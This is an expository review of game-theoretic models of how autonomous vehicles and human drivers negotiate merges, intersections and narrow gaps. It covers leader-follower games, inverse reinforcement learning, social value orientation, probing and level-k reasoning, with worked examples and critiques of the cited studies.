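A leader-follower game determines which car goes first at the narrow gap. Suppose car A commits first and B's driver sees A's choice before choosing. If A goes, B will yield and A gets 0. If A yields, B will go and A gets −4. A's driver can predict this and goes, so A gets 0 and B gets −4. The simultaneous game had three equilibria, but this one has a single outcome, with no crash and no standoff.

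The leader picks the action *a* that gives it the highest payoff when the follower plays a best response to *a*. Leading at the gap is worth four seconds more than following, so both drivers want to lead. If both believe that they lead, both go and each loses 200. If both believe that they follow, each waits for the other to commit and loses 6. A modeller who names a leader decides who goes first, and needs a reason for that choice.

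### Where the leader comes from

Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, simulated two small cars approaching an intersection on crossing paths. Each car looked 1.5 seconds ahead and chose a new acceleration every tenth of a second. When both started from rest and played a simultaneous game, both yielded, so they avoided a crash without settling who would go first. Giving one car an initial speed advantage of 0.4 metres per second was enough to settle the order. Making one car the leader also settled it, although a leader could still yield if the predicted penalty for a collision was high enough.

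When Kataria and colleagues made both cars leaders, one car yielded, although the narrow-gap game predicts a crash. Their cars could change their decisions every tenth of a second, whereas cars in the narrow-gap game cannot back out once they commit. Real drivers can usually brake after setting off, so two drivers who both try to lead crash only if they notice the conflict too late to stop.

Real drivers also can't see a commitment the moment it is made. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) allows for this delay by assuming that the follower picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. At the gap, B's worst payoff is −200 if it goes and −6 if it yields, so B yields. A knows this and goes. The payoffs are still 0 and −4, but B now yields without seeing what A does, so it would yield even to a car that was waiting.

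If every vehicle is a robot that can communicate, a regulator can assign the order in which they move. *Who Plays First?* (2024) describes a regulator that calculates the best order for the whole group and broadcasts it, and each robot then plans around those ahead of it. An AV among human drivers has to infer who is leading from the drivers' movements.

*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats each driver's role, leader or follower, as unknown. The merging AV compares a driver's movements with what a leader and a follower would each have done, and revises the probability of each role. It then chooses among 162 trajectories, including some in which it abandons a lane change halfway, and keeps the estimated risk below a set limit. The AV merged safely 97.5% of the time in tests where the other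 cars followed paths recorded on a Californian highway, whatever the AV did. The result therefore shows how well the AV interpreted the traffic, but not whether drivers would have made room for it.

The narrow-gap example shows how much evidence such an estimate needs. The AV should go only if it is more than 97% sure that the other driver will yield. Suppose it starts at 50% and each sign of slowing is three times as likely from a follower as from a leader. One sign raises the probability to 75% and three raise it to 96.4%, still too low. The AV needs four independent signs, and successive moments of a single braking manoeuvre are not independent.

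*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) describes a player who estimates the other's role in a similar way and then tends to take the opposite one. This player assumes that the other's role is constant, which is false if both drivers adapt this way. They may then swap roles at the same moment, like two people trying to pass each other in a corridor.

### Planning through the other driver's response

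*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) made the AV the leader. It simplified the full game by assuming that the human treats the AV's plan as fixed and responds to it as well as possible. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) explains that the game was simplified because the full version takes too long to compute, it has several equilibria, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks.

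The planner needs to know the human's payoffs, which Sadigh estimated from demonstrations in a driving simulator by inverse reinforcement learning. While driving, it repeats these steps:

1. Take a candidate plan *r* for the AV's steering and acceleration over a short horizon.
2. Calculate *h*\*(*r*), the human's best response if the AV carries out *r* exactly.
3. Score the two paths together using the AV's own payoffs.
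4. Adjust *r* in the direction that raises the score, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until no small adjustment helps.
5. Carry out the first moment of the plan, observe the road again and start over.

Step 4 requires the planner to know how the score changes with *r*. If R is the AV's payoff, the rate of change is

dR/d*r* = ∂R/∂*r* + (∂R/∂*h*)(d*h*\*/d*r*).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the AV's plan, and a planner with a fixed forecast of the human's path uses only this term. The second term is the indirect effect through the human, which is how far the human's path would shift multiplied by how much that shift affects the AV's objective.

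The planner can calculate that shift without trying out every response. At a best response, a small change in *h* leaves the human's payoff H unchanged, so ∂H/∂*h* = 0. This must remain true when *r* changes, which gives

d*h*\*/d*r* = −(∂²H/∂*h*²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂*h*∂*r*.

Suppose, for example, that a driver behind the AV wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also to match the AV's speed. Let *h* now be the driver's speed and *r* the AV's, and let the driver's payoff be −(*h* − 30)² − (*h* − *r*)². The second derivative with respect to *h* is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives ½. The driver therefore slows by half a metre per second for each metre per second that the AV slows.

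The AV can use this to make room for itself. Once it has moved partway into a lane, the driver behind has a reason to brake, so a plan that begins with a nudge scores better than one that waits for a gap. In a poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, a planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind, while their planner merges ahead and expects the human to brake. At a four-way stop, their AV backs up slightly to get the human to go first. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes cases where the AV edges forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. The optimisation produces these manoeuvres without anyone having programmed them as signals.

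### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people who had held a driving licence for at least two years. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car, which they saw from above. In the control condition, the AV received payoffs for speed and for avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, it also received a payoff for having a particular effect on the human.

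| Effect the AV was rewarded for | What the AV did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Human moves left, or right | Occupied two lanes | Drivers moved the intended way in both versions (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001) |
| Human crosses the intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

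These statistics make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't show how large the effects are. Sadigh also reports that the drivers moved in the intended direction but didn't match the model exactly.

The study shows that an AV can deliberately change what people do. It is weaker evidence that people choose best responses, because almost any model of a driver predicts braking when a car cuts in. Testing that assumption would have required comparing this driver model with another. Sadigh expected the model to fail in adversarial situations, and a contested gap can become adversarial if the other driver is also trying to influence the AV.

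### How far ahead the human can see

In step 2, the human responds to a plan that the AV has not yet carried out. Sadigh justifies this by the short horizon, over which a person can roughly extrapolate what the AV is doing. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that this is unrealistic over longer horizons. In their view, Sadigh's planner merely reverses the roles in the usual driving software pipeline, so that the human has to adapt to the AV. Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues, in *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, put the horizon of Sadigh's 2016 planner at half a second and warn that the same assumption could make an AV overconfident over longer horizons.

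Suppose that the AV is three seconds from the narrow gap and plans to go. Its model assumes that B's driver will yield in response to that plan, so it values going at 0 and yielding at −4. But B's driver can't see the plan. If one driver in 20 fails to infer it in time and also goes, the AV's expected payoff from going is −10, and it should have yielded. Going and yielding have the same expected payoff when one driver in 50 does this. More careful calculation can't correct the error, because the model doesn't include drivers who miss the plan.

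A predictor called M2I has a similar one-way structure, dividing a pair of road users into one who influences and one who reacts. According to MIT's *Anticipating others' behavior on the road*, it can't account for a four-way stop where two drivers, both unsure who should yield, each nudge forward.

### A long game to guide a short plan

Fisac and colleagues replace the single commitment with a game of ten turns, each half a second long. In each turn the AV acts, the human sees that one action and responds, and the cars move to new positions. The human therefore never needs to know the AV's five-second plan. The human can also influence the AV, because each response changes the AV's best action in the next turn. The model allows for human mistakes by making the human more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions.

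Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last turn. For every state the cars could be in, they calculate what each driver would do and what the state is then worth to each of them. Realistic vehicle physics would produce far too many states to calculate, so they describe the road using only the cars' relative position and speed and the AV's position across the lanes. This gives a grid of about 74,000 states, or about 227,000 if the human can also change lanes. They calculate the values in advance and store them in a table.

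A second planner, with realistic physics, then works out the AV's actual steering and acceleration for the next half-second. It scores a candidate plan as

payoff over the next half-second + table value of the position reached.

For example, driving alongside another car just before a merge may carry no penalty in the next half-second, but that position has a low value in the table if it tends to end in a standoff.

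Fisac and colleagues compared the combined planner with the short-horizon planner alone on a simulated two-lane highway. In an easy merge, both got in front of the human's car, but the combined planner did so faster. When the AV started behind in the other lane, the short-horizon planner passed the human but never merged, while the combined planner did both. When the AV started behind in the same lane, the combined planner overtook the human, while the short-horizon planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind.

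Fisac and colleagues tested whether the combined planner did better simply because it looked further ahead. They extended the short-horizon planner to two seconds and restarted its search from several different trajectories. It could no longer run in real time, and it still failed to overtake. With a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, the AV braked abruptly because its planner predicted at every step that the driver would speed up out of its way. At least in this scenario, the problem was the model's assumption about what the driver knew.

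They had also dropped the second term of Sadigh's formula, which accounts for how the AV's actions affect its own outcome through the human's response, from the detailed planner. When they put it back, the AV in the harder merge cut in before it had finished passing and hit the human's car. The term lets the AV plan to make the human give way, so it can also lead the AV to merge when there isn't enough room.

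The comparison has weaknesses. The human driver was simulated and could accurately predict the AV's actions over the next half-second. Success meant that the AV overtook the human and merged in front, which favours an assertive planner. In one overtaking run the AV reached 39.94 m/s (144 km/h), nearly 5 m/s above its target speed. With the larger table, it first closed in behind the human to press them into changing lanes, which most drivers would call tailgating. Fisac and colleagues say that an AV's aggressiveness depends on the payoffs its designer chooses, and that a designer could penalise it for making others manoeuvre abruptly. The AV's behaviour also depended on how reliable the human was assumed to be. When they made the modelled driver much more erratic, the AV stayed behind.

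Stefansson and colleagues tried the approach with a person using a keyboard to drive a simulated car beside a convoy of four partly automated trucks. When an oncoming car was about to appear in the driver's lane, the nearest truck, using the longer game, predicted that the driver would cut in and opened a gap early. A truck with only the half-second horizon began braking only once the car was merging, and in one run almost hit it. When the driver had no urgent need to merge, the truck with the longer game closed the gap slightly. They used one recording of the driver for both trucks, so the driver could not respond to the second one. Recording with the other truck first gave similar results.

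### The order of moves in recorded traffic

All of these models assume an order of moves. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in 11,879 encounters between vehicles from six datasets of recorded traffic. They used maps and trajectories to find pairs of vehicles that were merging, on crossing paths, or following one behind the other. They kept a pair if at least one vehicle's speed changed much more than usual.

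For each vehicle, they estimated the speed it would have kept if it had simply followed its lane, allowing for bends and stop lines. A change of behaviour began when the actual speed differed from this estimate by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They called an encounter concurrent if all the changes began within 0.4 seconds of each other, sequential if the two vehicles changed more than 0.4 seconds apart, and one-sided if only one vehicle changed.

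Across the collections and types of encounter, 34 to 59% were concurrent and 34 to 55% sequential. At most 13% were one-sided. But more than half of the 11,879 encounters were cases of one car following another, where the road already settles who is in front. The 2,270 encounters on crossing paths are closer to a contest over who goes first:

| Collection | Encounters on crossing paths | Concurrent | Sequential |
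|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 436 | 44% | 49% |
| inD | 121 | 46% | 50% |
| rounD | 906 | 34% | 53% |
| Waymo | 491 | 52% | 41% |
| nuPlan | 316 | 55% | 34% |

(The sixth collection, highD, covers German motorways and has none.) Neither pattern dominates, even for the same type of encounter. Li and colleagues conclude that simultaneous and leader-follower games suit different encounters, and that a modeller cannot choose between them from road geometry alone.

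They also found that the order was stable, meaning it reversed at most once, in at least 80% of sequential encounters, and they take this as support for leader-follower models. But the typical encounter lasted only two to three and a half seconds, and a change had to persist for 0.4 seconds to count, so the order had little time to reverse twice.

### Timing and decisions

Li and colleagues next asked whether, after one vehicle changed, the other began a new change within two seconds. This happened in about 41% of the pairs they could assess. In the other 59%, the second vehicle had already begun to change before the first one did. The calculation leaves out every case in which no response occurred.

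Even a perfect leader-follower pair might score only 50% on this measure. If A slows and B then responds, the encounter is a response when measured from A to B, but a case in which A had already changed when measured from B to A. Li and colleagues define the measure separately for each direction, but they also describe the first vehicle to change as the source, which would leave few cases of the second kind to count. If they did count both directions, 41% is not far below the maximum for a purely sequential encounter.

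About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, but even a driver who expects to brake usually needs about 0.7 seconds to see a hazard and move a foot to the pedal. So most of the responses are probably not reactions to the change just before them. Only about 15% of the assessable pairs showed a response slower than 0.4 seconds (36% of the 41% that showed any response).

The detection threshold accounts for some of the fast responses. If A brakes at 1 metre per second squared, its speed changes by the threshold amount, 0.3 metres per second, after 0.3 seconds. If B starts to brake 0.6 seconds after A, but three times as hard, B crosses the threshold 0.1 seconds after it starts. The measured delay is then 0.4 seconds instead of the true 0.6. The threshold can also make the measured delay too long, so it can't explain why most responses are this fast.

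Drivers also anticipate one another. B's driver may have seen A's indicator, or a gap closing ahead of A, and begun to slow before A's speed changed. Or both drivers may have been reacting to a third car. In each case the two cars change speed at close to the same time, but neither change caused the other.

A modeller also can't tell who led from the order in which the drivers change speed. At the narrow gap, the leader may simply keep going at the same speed, so the only recorded change is the follower's. If B slows early to let A through and A then speeds up, B changed first, but a modeller might still call A the leader because A went first. Two drivers who settled the order by eye contact can change speed together, which looks like a simultaneous game. Li and colleagues accept that timing alone can't establish what drivers knew, wanted or decided.

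An experimenter can learn more by controlling one of the cars. If an AV approached similar gaps many times and slowed at randomly chosen distances, any consistent difference in the other drivers' behavior would have to come from the AV. The delay before that difference appeared would also show how long drivers take to respond to a commitment, and so how early an AV must commit in order to lead.

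## Estimating what the other driver wants

A leader can predict the follower's best response only if it knows the follower's payoffs. The narrow-gap example gives these payoffs, but on the road an AV has to estimate them, partly from recordings of other people's driving and partly from what this driver does in the few seconds of the encounter.

### Learning payoffs from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's payoffs from their behaviour by searching for payoffs that would make that behaviour sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the payoffs and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) traces the idea of inverse reinforcement learning to Kalman and its first formulation under this name to 2000.

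Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to drivers on US Highway 101. They write the payoff of a trajectory ζ as a weighted sum:

R(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + … + θₖfₖ(ζ)

Each feature *f* measures something a driver might care about, and its weight θ is how much the driver cares about it. The features are speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), closeness to the cars in front and behind, collisions, and how much the driver's manoeuvre makes other people brake.

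Nobody drives perfectly, so the method assumes that people choose nearly optimally. The probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its payoff:

P(ζ) = e^R(ζ) / (the sum of e^R over all the candidate trajectories)

If one trajectory is worth one unit more than another, the driver is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

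Suppose a driver on the main road often has the chance to open a gap for a merging car and does so 27% of the time, losing 2 seconds each time. If lost time is the only feature and has a weight of θ per second, the odds against opening the gap are e^(2θ) to 1. The observed odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, so 2θ is about 1 and the driver's weight on time is about 0.5 per second. With many features, a computer adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's predicted trajectories have the same average features as the observed ones.

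Huang and colleagues cut each vehicle's journey of about a minute into 50 five-second clips. They fitted the weights to 35 clips and tested them on the other 15. For each clip, they generated about 30 alternative trajectories with different speeds and lanes, and simulated how nearby cars would have braked in response. Weights fitted to each driver separately predicted that driver's path better than one set of weights for all drivers. Drivers therefore differ consistently from clip to clip, though the test covers only about a minute of each driver's trip.

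Recordings reveal drivers' preferences only about things that happen in them. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight on collisions at −10 instead of learning it, because this made the model more accurate. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with stopping. Its drivers were almost always cruising, so the fitted weights did not penalize standing still. At the narrow gap, the break-even point depends on how bad a crash and a standoff are for the driver, and recordings of smooth traffic contain few of either. Researchers can learn some of these missing preferences by asking people which of two drives they prefer, a method that Sadigh lists alongside demonstrations in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. But people may not drive in traffic the way they say they prefer in a simulator.

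### Adding the other driver's payoff

Fitting the weights for one vehicle took Huang and colleagues about 18 minutes, far too long for an encounter. An AV can learn most of the payoff function beforehand and leave one number to estimate on the road. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, chose social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to another's payoff beside their own. They express it as an angle φ, and driver 1 maximises

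U₁ = cos(φ) × r₁ + sin(φ) × r₂

where r₁ is the driver's own payoff and r₂ is the other driver's. An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and ignores r₂. At 45° (prosocial) the two payoffs count equally, and at 90° (altruistic) only the other's counts. At −45° (competitive) the driver wants to come out ahead of the other. In laboratory games, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic.

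Suppose again that opening a gap delays the main-road driver by 2 seconds and saves the merging driver 6. Opening it is worthwhile if 6 sin(φ) is more than 2 cos(φ), which is true for angles from about 18° to 90°. A prosocial driver therefore makes room, unlike an egoistic one, so an AV that knew the angle could predict the outcome.

Schwarting and colleagues estimate the angle during the encounter by repeating these steps:

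1. Take a range of possible angles for the other driver.
2. For each angle, solve the game between the cars and predict the path the driver would take.
3. Compare each prediction with the path the driver is taking. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. Use the most likely angle to predict the next few seconds.

They tested the method on 92 merges from NGSIM, a public collection of recorded American highway traffic:

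| How the model predicts the drivers' paths | Mean squared error in position, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline: each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Game between egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The headline 25% reduction in error is the difference between the first and last rows. Some of that reduction comes from modelling the interaction at all. Estimating the angle reduces the error by about 20% compared with the game between egoistic drivers. Re-estimating it during the merge is about 8% better than keeping it fixed.

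It is less clear that the angle measures what a driver wants. In one merge, the estimate for the main-road driver was egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five seconds, when the driver dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car was in and the driver closed the gap. A driver's personality does not change that quickly. An egoistic driver would also drop back if the other car had already pushed in far enough to make holding speed dangerous, so the angle may partly just describe the braking it is supposed to explain. The same doubt applies to the finding that merging drivers are more competitive than others, because anyone whose lane is about to end has to push in.

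*SocialTraj* (2025) estimated that the angle of a driver who made room during a merge on another Californian highway rose from about 0° to about 135°, which it describes as strongly altruistic. But the cosine of 135° is negative, so taken literally, a driver with that angle would want to lose time. A high angle may predict that a driver will make room without plausibly describing the driver's motives.

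### Two courteous drivers at the narrow gap

If both drivers at the narrow gap have an angle of 45°, each values an outcome at about 0.71 times the sum of the two payoffs. The factor of 0.71 applies to every outcome and so affects no choice. Without it, the game is:

| | Car B goes | Car B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car A goes** | −400, −400 | −4, −4 |
| **Car A yields** | −4, −4 | −12, −12 |

The same two pure equilibria remain. In the mixed equilibrium, B's probability of going, *p*, now satisfies:

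−400*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = −4*p* − 12(1 − *p*), so *p* = 8/404, or about 2%.

The figure was 3% between egoistic drivers. With goodwill, both cars yield in 96% of encounters instead of 94%, so the standoff becomes slightly more common.

Prosocial drivers don't compete to lead, because they don't mind which car goes as long as exactly one does, but they still have to work out which one. Two pure altruists would have the same two pure-strategy equilibria, and in the mixed equilibrium each would go 1% of the time.

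A competitive driver, at −45°, maximises their own payoff minus the other driver's. A crash that gives both drivers a payoff of −200 makes this difference zero, while yielding as the other goes makes it −4. Going is therefore best whatever the other driver does, and two such drivers always crash. No sane driver is that competitive, so a modeller should not apply the angle to crashes without a separate limit. Schwarting and colleagues keep their safety requirements as constraints that the planner may not break.

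### One Bayesian update

An AV can revise its estimate of a driver's type the same way it revises its estimate of who is leading. Suppose B's driver is either courteous or assertive. A courteous driver goes at the gap 1% of the time and an assertive driver 50%. The AV initially assumes that 60% of drivers are courteous. Then it sees B slow down early, which 60% of courteous drivers do but only 10% of assertive ones.

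Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each type by the probability that this type would behave as observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(courteous, given that B slowed) = (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%.

If B had not slowed, the same calculation would have given 0.24 / 0.60, or 40%.

For simplicity, suppose the slowing matters only as evidence of B's type. The chance that B goes is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. This is above the break-even point of 3%, so the AV should still yield even though B's driver is very probably courteous. An AV that considered only the most likely type would put the chance at 1% and go, for an expected payoff of −11.8 instead of the −5.9 from yielding. After another independent sign of the same strength, the probability that the driver is courteous would be 98% and the chance of B going 1.9%,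 so the AV could go.

*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) compared two planners in simulated intersections and merges. The planner that used a full probability distribution over the other drivers' intentions kept a larger minimum distance from them than the one that planned only for the most likely intention.

### Probing

In a simulated merge by Schwarting and colleagues, the AV couldn't estimate the other driver's angle well until it neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. Before that, a generous driver and a selfish one had no reason to behave differently from each other. An AV can estimate the angle sooner by making a small move to see how the other driver reacts, which is called probing.

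Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that probes. It extends their planner that influences people by adding a reward for learning. The planner measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the type is certain. It scores a plan as

(entropy now − expected entropy after the driver reacts) + λ × (the AV's ordinary driving payoff)

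where λ is a number that the researchers set by experiment. In the worked example, the AV's starting belief of 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If B slows, which happens 40% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47. If B doesn't slow, the belief becomes 40% to 60% and the entropy stays at 0.97. Watching for this reaction is therefore worth 0.2 bits on average.

A planner that rewards only entropy reduction will also seek information it can't use. One sign of slowing made the AV much surer of B's type, but the AV still had to yield. A probe's value is easier to interpret in seconds. Under its starting belief, the AV does best to yield, with an expected payoff of −5.6. If a probe could reveal the type with certainty, the AV would go against courteous drivers (−2) and yield to assertive ones (−5), which averages −3.2, so the probe is worth up to 2.4 seconds. If a crash is counted as a loss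 of 200 seconds, that gain disappears when the probe itself causes a crash more than about 1.2% of the time.

Sadigh and colleagues tried to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones by having an AV nudge into the driver's lane, brake slightly in front of the driver, or inch into an intersection. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, sometimes instructed to watch the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The AV identified the driver's state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. As it learned that a driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection.

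The AV gave "attentive" an average probability of 66% when the driver was attentive and 34% when the driver was distracted, with probing and watching combined over the whole of each run. The difference is real, but 66% is far below the 97% confidence needed for the narrow gap. The researchers also modeled distracted drivers by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions, which treats distraction as a weaker preference for avoiding crashes rather than as an error.

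Probing puts at risk the inattentive drivers it is meant to identify. When a car nudges into the lane, an attentive driver brakes, but a driver looking at a phone may keep coming. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is unsolved, that people may dislike being probed, and that a defensive driver may turn aggressive in response. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) raises the question of what happens if the human knows that the robot is learning. A driver who knew that the AV yields to assertive drivers would have good reason to appear assertive.

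An AV can also learn nothing from a probe that is too forceful, because once a car has plainly committed to the gap, yielding is the best response for courteous and egoistic drivers alike. In a merge simulated in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), the AV accelerates, the other car yields, and the AV infers that the other driver is cautious. This inference is correct in the simulation, where the other driver is either cautious or aggressive and the planner has an accurate model of how each would react. A real driver might yield only to avoid a crash and be much less accommodating at the next gap.

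Engineers call this balance between acting well now and learning for later "dual control". *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) applies it to motorway merging. The AV may need to probe only briefly. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a merge in which a short burst of acceleration lets the AV go in front, while planners that don't seek information merge behind. A version that switches between controllers also merged in front, using the probing controller for only 8.6% of the manoeuvre. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a probing AV merged safely, but AVs using two other planners hit the approaching car after overestimating the chance that it would yield.

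The planner in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) becomes less cautious as its estimate of the other driver's type becomes more certain, so it moves from probing to merging without a fixed threshold. It had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions of the planners compared. But the tests were two-car simulations that assumed the other driver's type stayed the same. If a real driver fits none of the types in the model, the planner can still assign a high probability to one of them and reduce its safety margin without justification.

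### Reading the situation as well as the driver

Some researchers no longer try to assign each driver a fixed type. In *Enhancing Social Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023) estimate an "interaction orientation" for a driver going straight through an intersection without signals while another car turns left across their path. It ranges from 0 (taking priority) to 1 (yielding). The estimate combines the situation (which car would arrive first and how hard it would have to brake) with how far the driver has moved forward, relative to the shortest and longest distances that would avoid a collision. The AV updates the estimate continually and uses it to select one of three sets of payoff weights, learned from traffic at an intersection in Tianjin.

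This model predicted who went first in 88% of 1,586 recorded segments, compared with 83% for a game with one set of weights. Its error was lowest when the driver showed a clear tendency to go or to yield. When the driver showed no clear tendency, which is when the AV most needs the estimate, the error was 0.254, hardly better than the 0.266 that the game with one set of weights had over all cases.

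A label based on a few seconds of driving can also reflect the traffic rather than the driver. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) learns a weight for each driver and interprets it as sensitivity to safety, with large weights indicating caution. These large weights occur mostly at low speeds, but a driver may be slow because the car ahead is slow, and then speed up as soon as the road clears.

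### Hurry, place and the vehicle itself

Even an accurate estimate can go out of date, because a driver's weights change with circumstances. Suppose B's driver is late and every second of waiting now counts double, so that yielding is worth −8 and a standoff −12. The driver's break-even point rises from 3% to 12/204, or 5.9%. The same driver will now go at nearly twice the risk, for a reason that can't be seen by looking at the car.

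An AV also cannot assume that people become bolder the longer they wait. Crosato and colleagues review evidence that heavy traffic leads pedestrians to accept smaller gaps as waiting becomes more burdensome, but also substantial evidence that pedestrians who wait are more cautious and less likely to take a risky gap. Both findings could be true, because each person may grow less patient at the kerb while the boldest people cross early, leaving mostly careful people waiting.

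Weights also depend on place. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates what drivers have in common from weights that represent the local driving culture, so that engineers can keep the common part and learn new weights for each place. Without such an adjustment, an AV trained where drivers readily make room would predict the same behavior in a city where they don't.

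The recordings used to learn payoffs mostly show people interacting with other people, but people may treat an AV differently. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* starts from the idea that people weigh the gains of breaking a social rule against the losses. An AV that always avoids conflict lowers those losses. The paper therefore presents the design of a virtual-reality experiment in which participants deliver pizza on foot. The design varies both the urgency of the delivery and whether the approaching vehicle is automated.

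If people do exploit AVs in this way, an AV may infer the wrong reason. A driver who is certain that the AV will yield does best by going, whether the driver is egoistic, prosocial or altruistic. The AV would then raise its estimate that the driver is selfish, when the driver may only have predicted correctly that the AV would yield.

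## Modelling people who reason only a few steps ahead

An AV that knew another driver's payoffs exactly would still need to know how the driver uses them to decide. In a Nash equilibrium, every player picks the action with the highest payoff and completely understands how the others decide. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* that drivers don't reliably do either.

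To play the mixed equilibrium at the narrow gap, each driver would have to calculate the 3% probability and then go exactly that often. Real drivers also have more than two actions. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, point out that a driver has infinitely many possible trajectories and almost no time to consider them. Models of bounded rationality account for this by limiting how many steps ahead people reason or by allowing for mistakes.

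### Level-k reasoning

In level-k reasoning, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering what anyone else will decide. A level-1 driver best-responds to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on. Suppose that level-0 drivers at the narrow gap simply keep going:

| Driver | Expects the other driver to | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | (no expectation) | Goes, by rule |
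| Level 1 | Go | Yield |
| Level 2 | Yield | Go |
| Level 3 | Go | Yield |

When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-1 driver yields, the level-2 driver goes, and each has correctly predicted the other's action. Two level-1 drivers both yield and lose 6 seconds each, while two level-2 drivers both go and crash. An AV that predicts what other road users will do before planning its own actions is in effect a level-1 player, because its prediction doesn't account for its own plan.

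Cognitive hierarchy models differ from level-k models only in assuming that a driver expects a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one immediately below. Suppose 10% of drivers are level 0, 60% level 1 and 30% level 2. A level-2 driver then believes that 14% of other drivers are level 0 and will go. This is well above the break-even point of 3%, so the level-2 driver yields instead of going. Two drivers picked at random would both go in 16% of encounters under level-k reasoning, but in only 1% under the cognitive hierarchy. Even 1% is far too high a crash rate for a real street, because real drivers can brake after a wrong first guess.

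Level-k reasoning also saves computation by replacing two interdependent decisions with a short chain of one-way responses. *ReWAM* (2026) uses it for this reason in a driving system that learns to predict how a scene will develop.

### Simulated traffic made of level-k drivers

Engineers test AV software in simulation before they try it on the road, so they need simulated drivers who react to the AV. Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators still mostly use simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A group including Nan Li, Ilya Kolmanovsky and Anouck Girard at the University of Michigan instead simulated traffic with level-k drivers.

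Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) describe their first simulator, a three-lane highway, in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*. A level-0 driver brakes when the car in front is too close and never changes lanes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a level-1 driver in traffic of only level-0 drivers, then trained a level-2 driver among level-1 drivers. Each driver sees only roughly where nearby cars are ("close", "nominal" or "far") and whether they are approaching.

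They used this traffic to compare two AV controllers. One was a leader-follower planner that prepared for the worst actions the two cars behind the AV might take. The other was a decision tree that tried all 49 sequences of two actions and assumed that every other car would hold its speed and lane. When all the other drivers were level-0, no car entered the AV's safety zone under either controller. In traffic with 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, cars often entered it under both. Many of these failures occurred when the AV and another car moved into the same lane at the same time.

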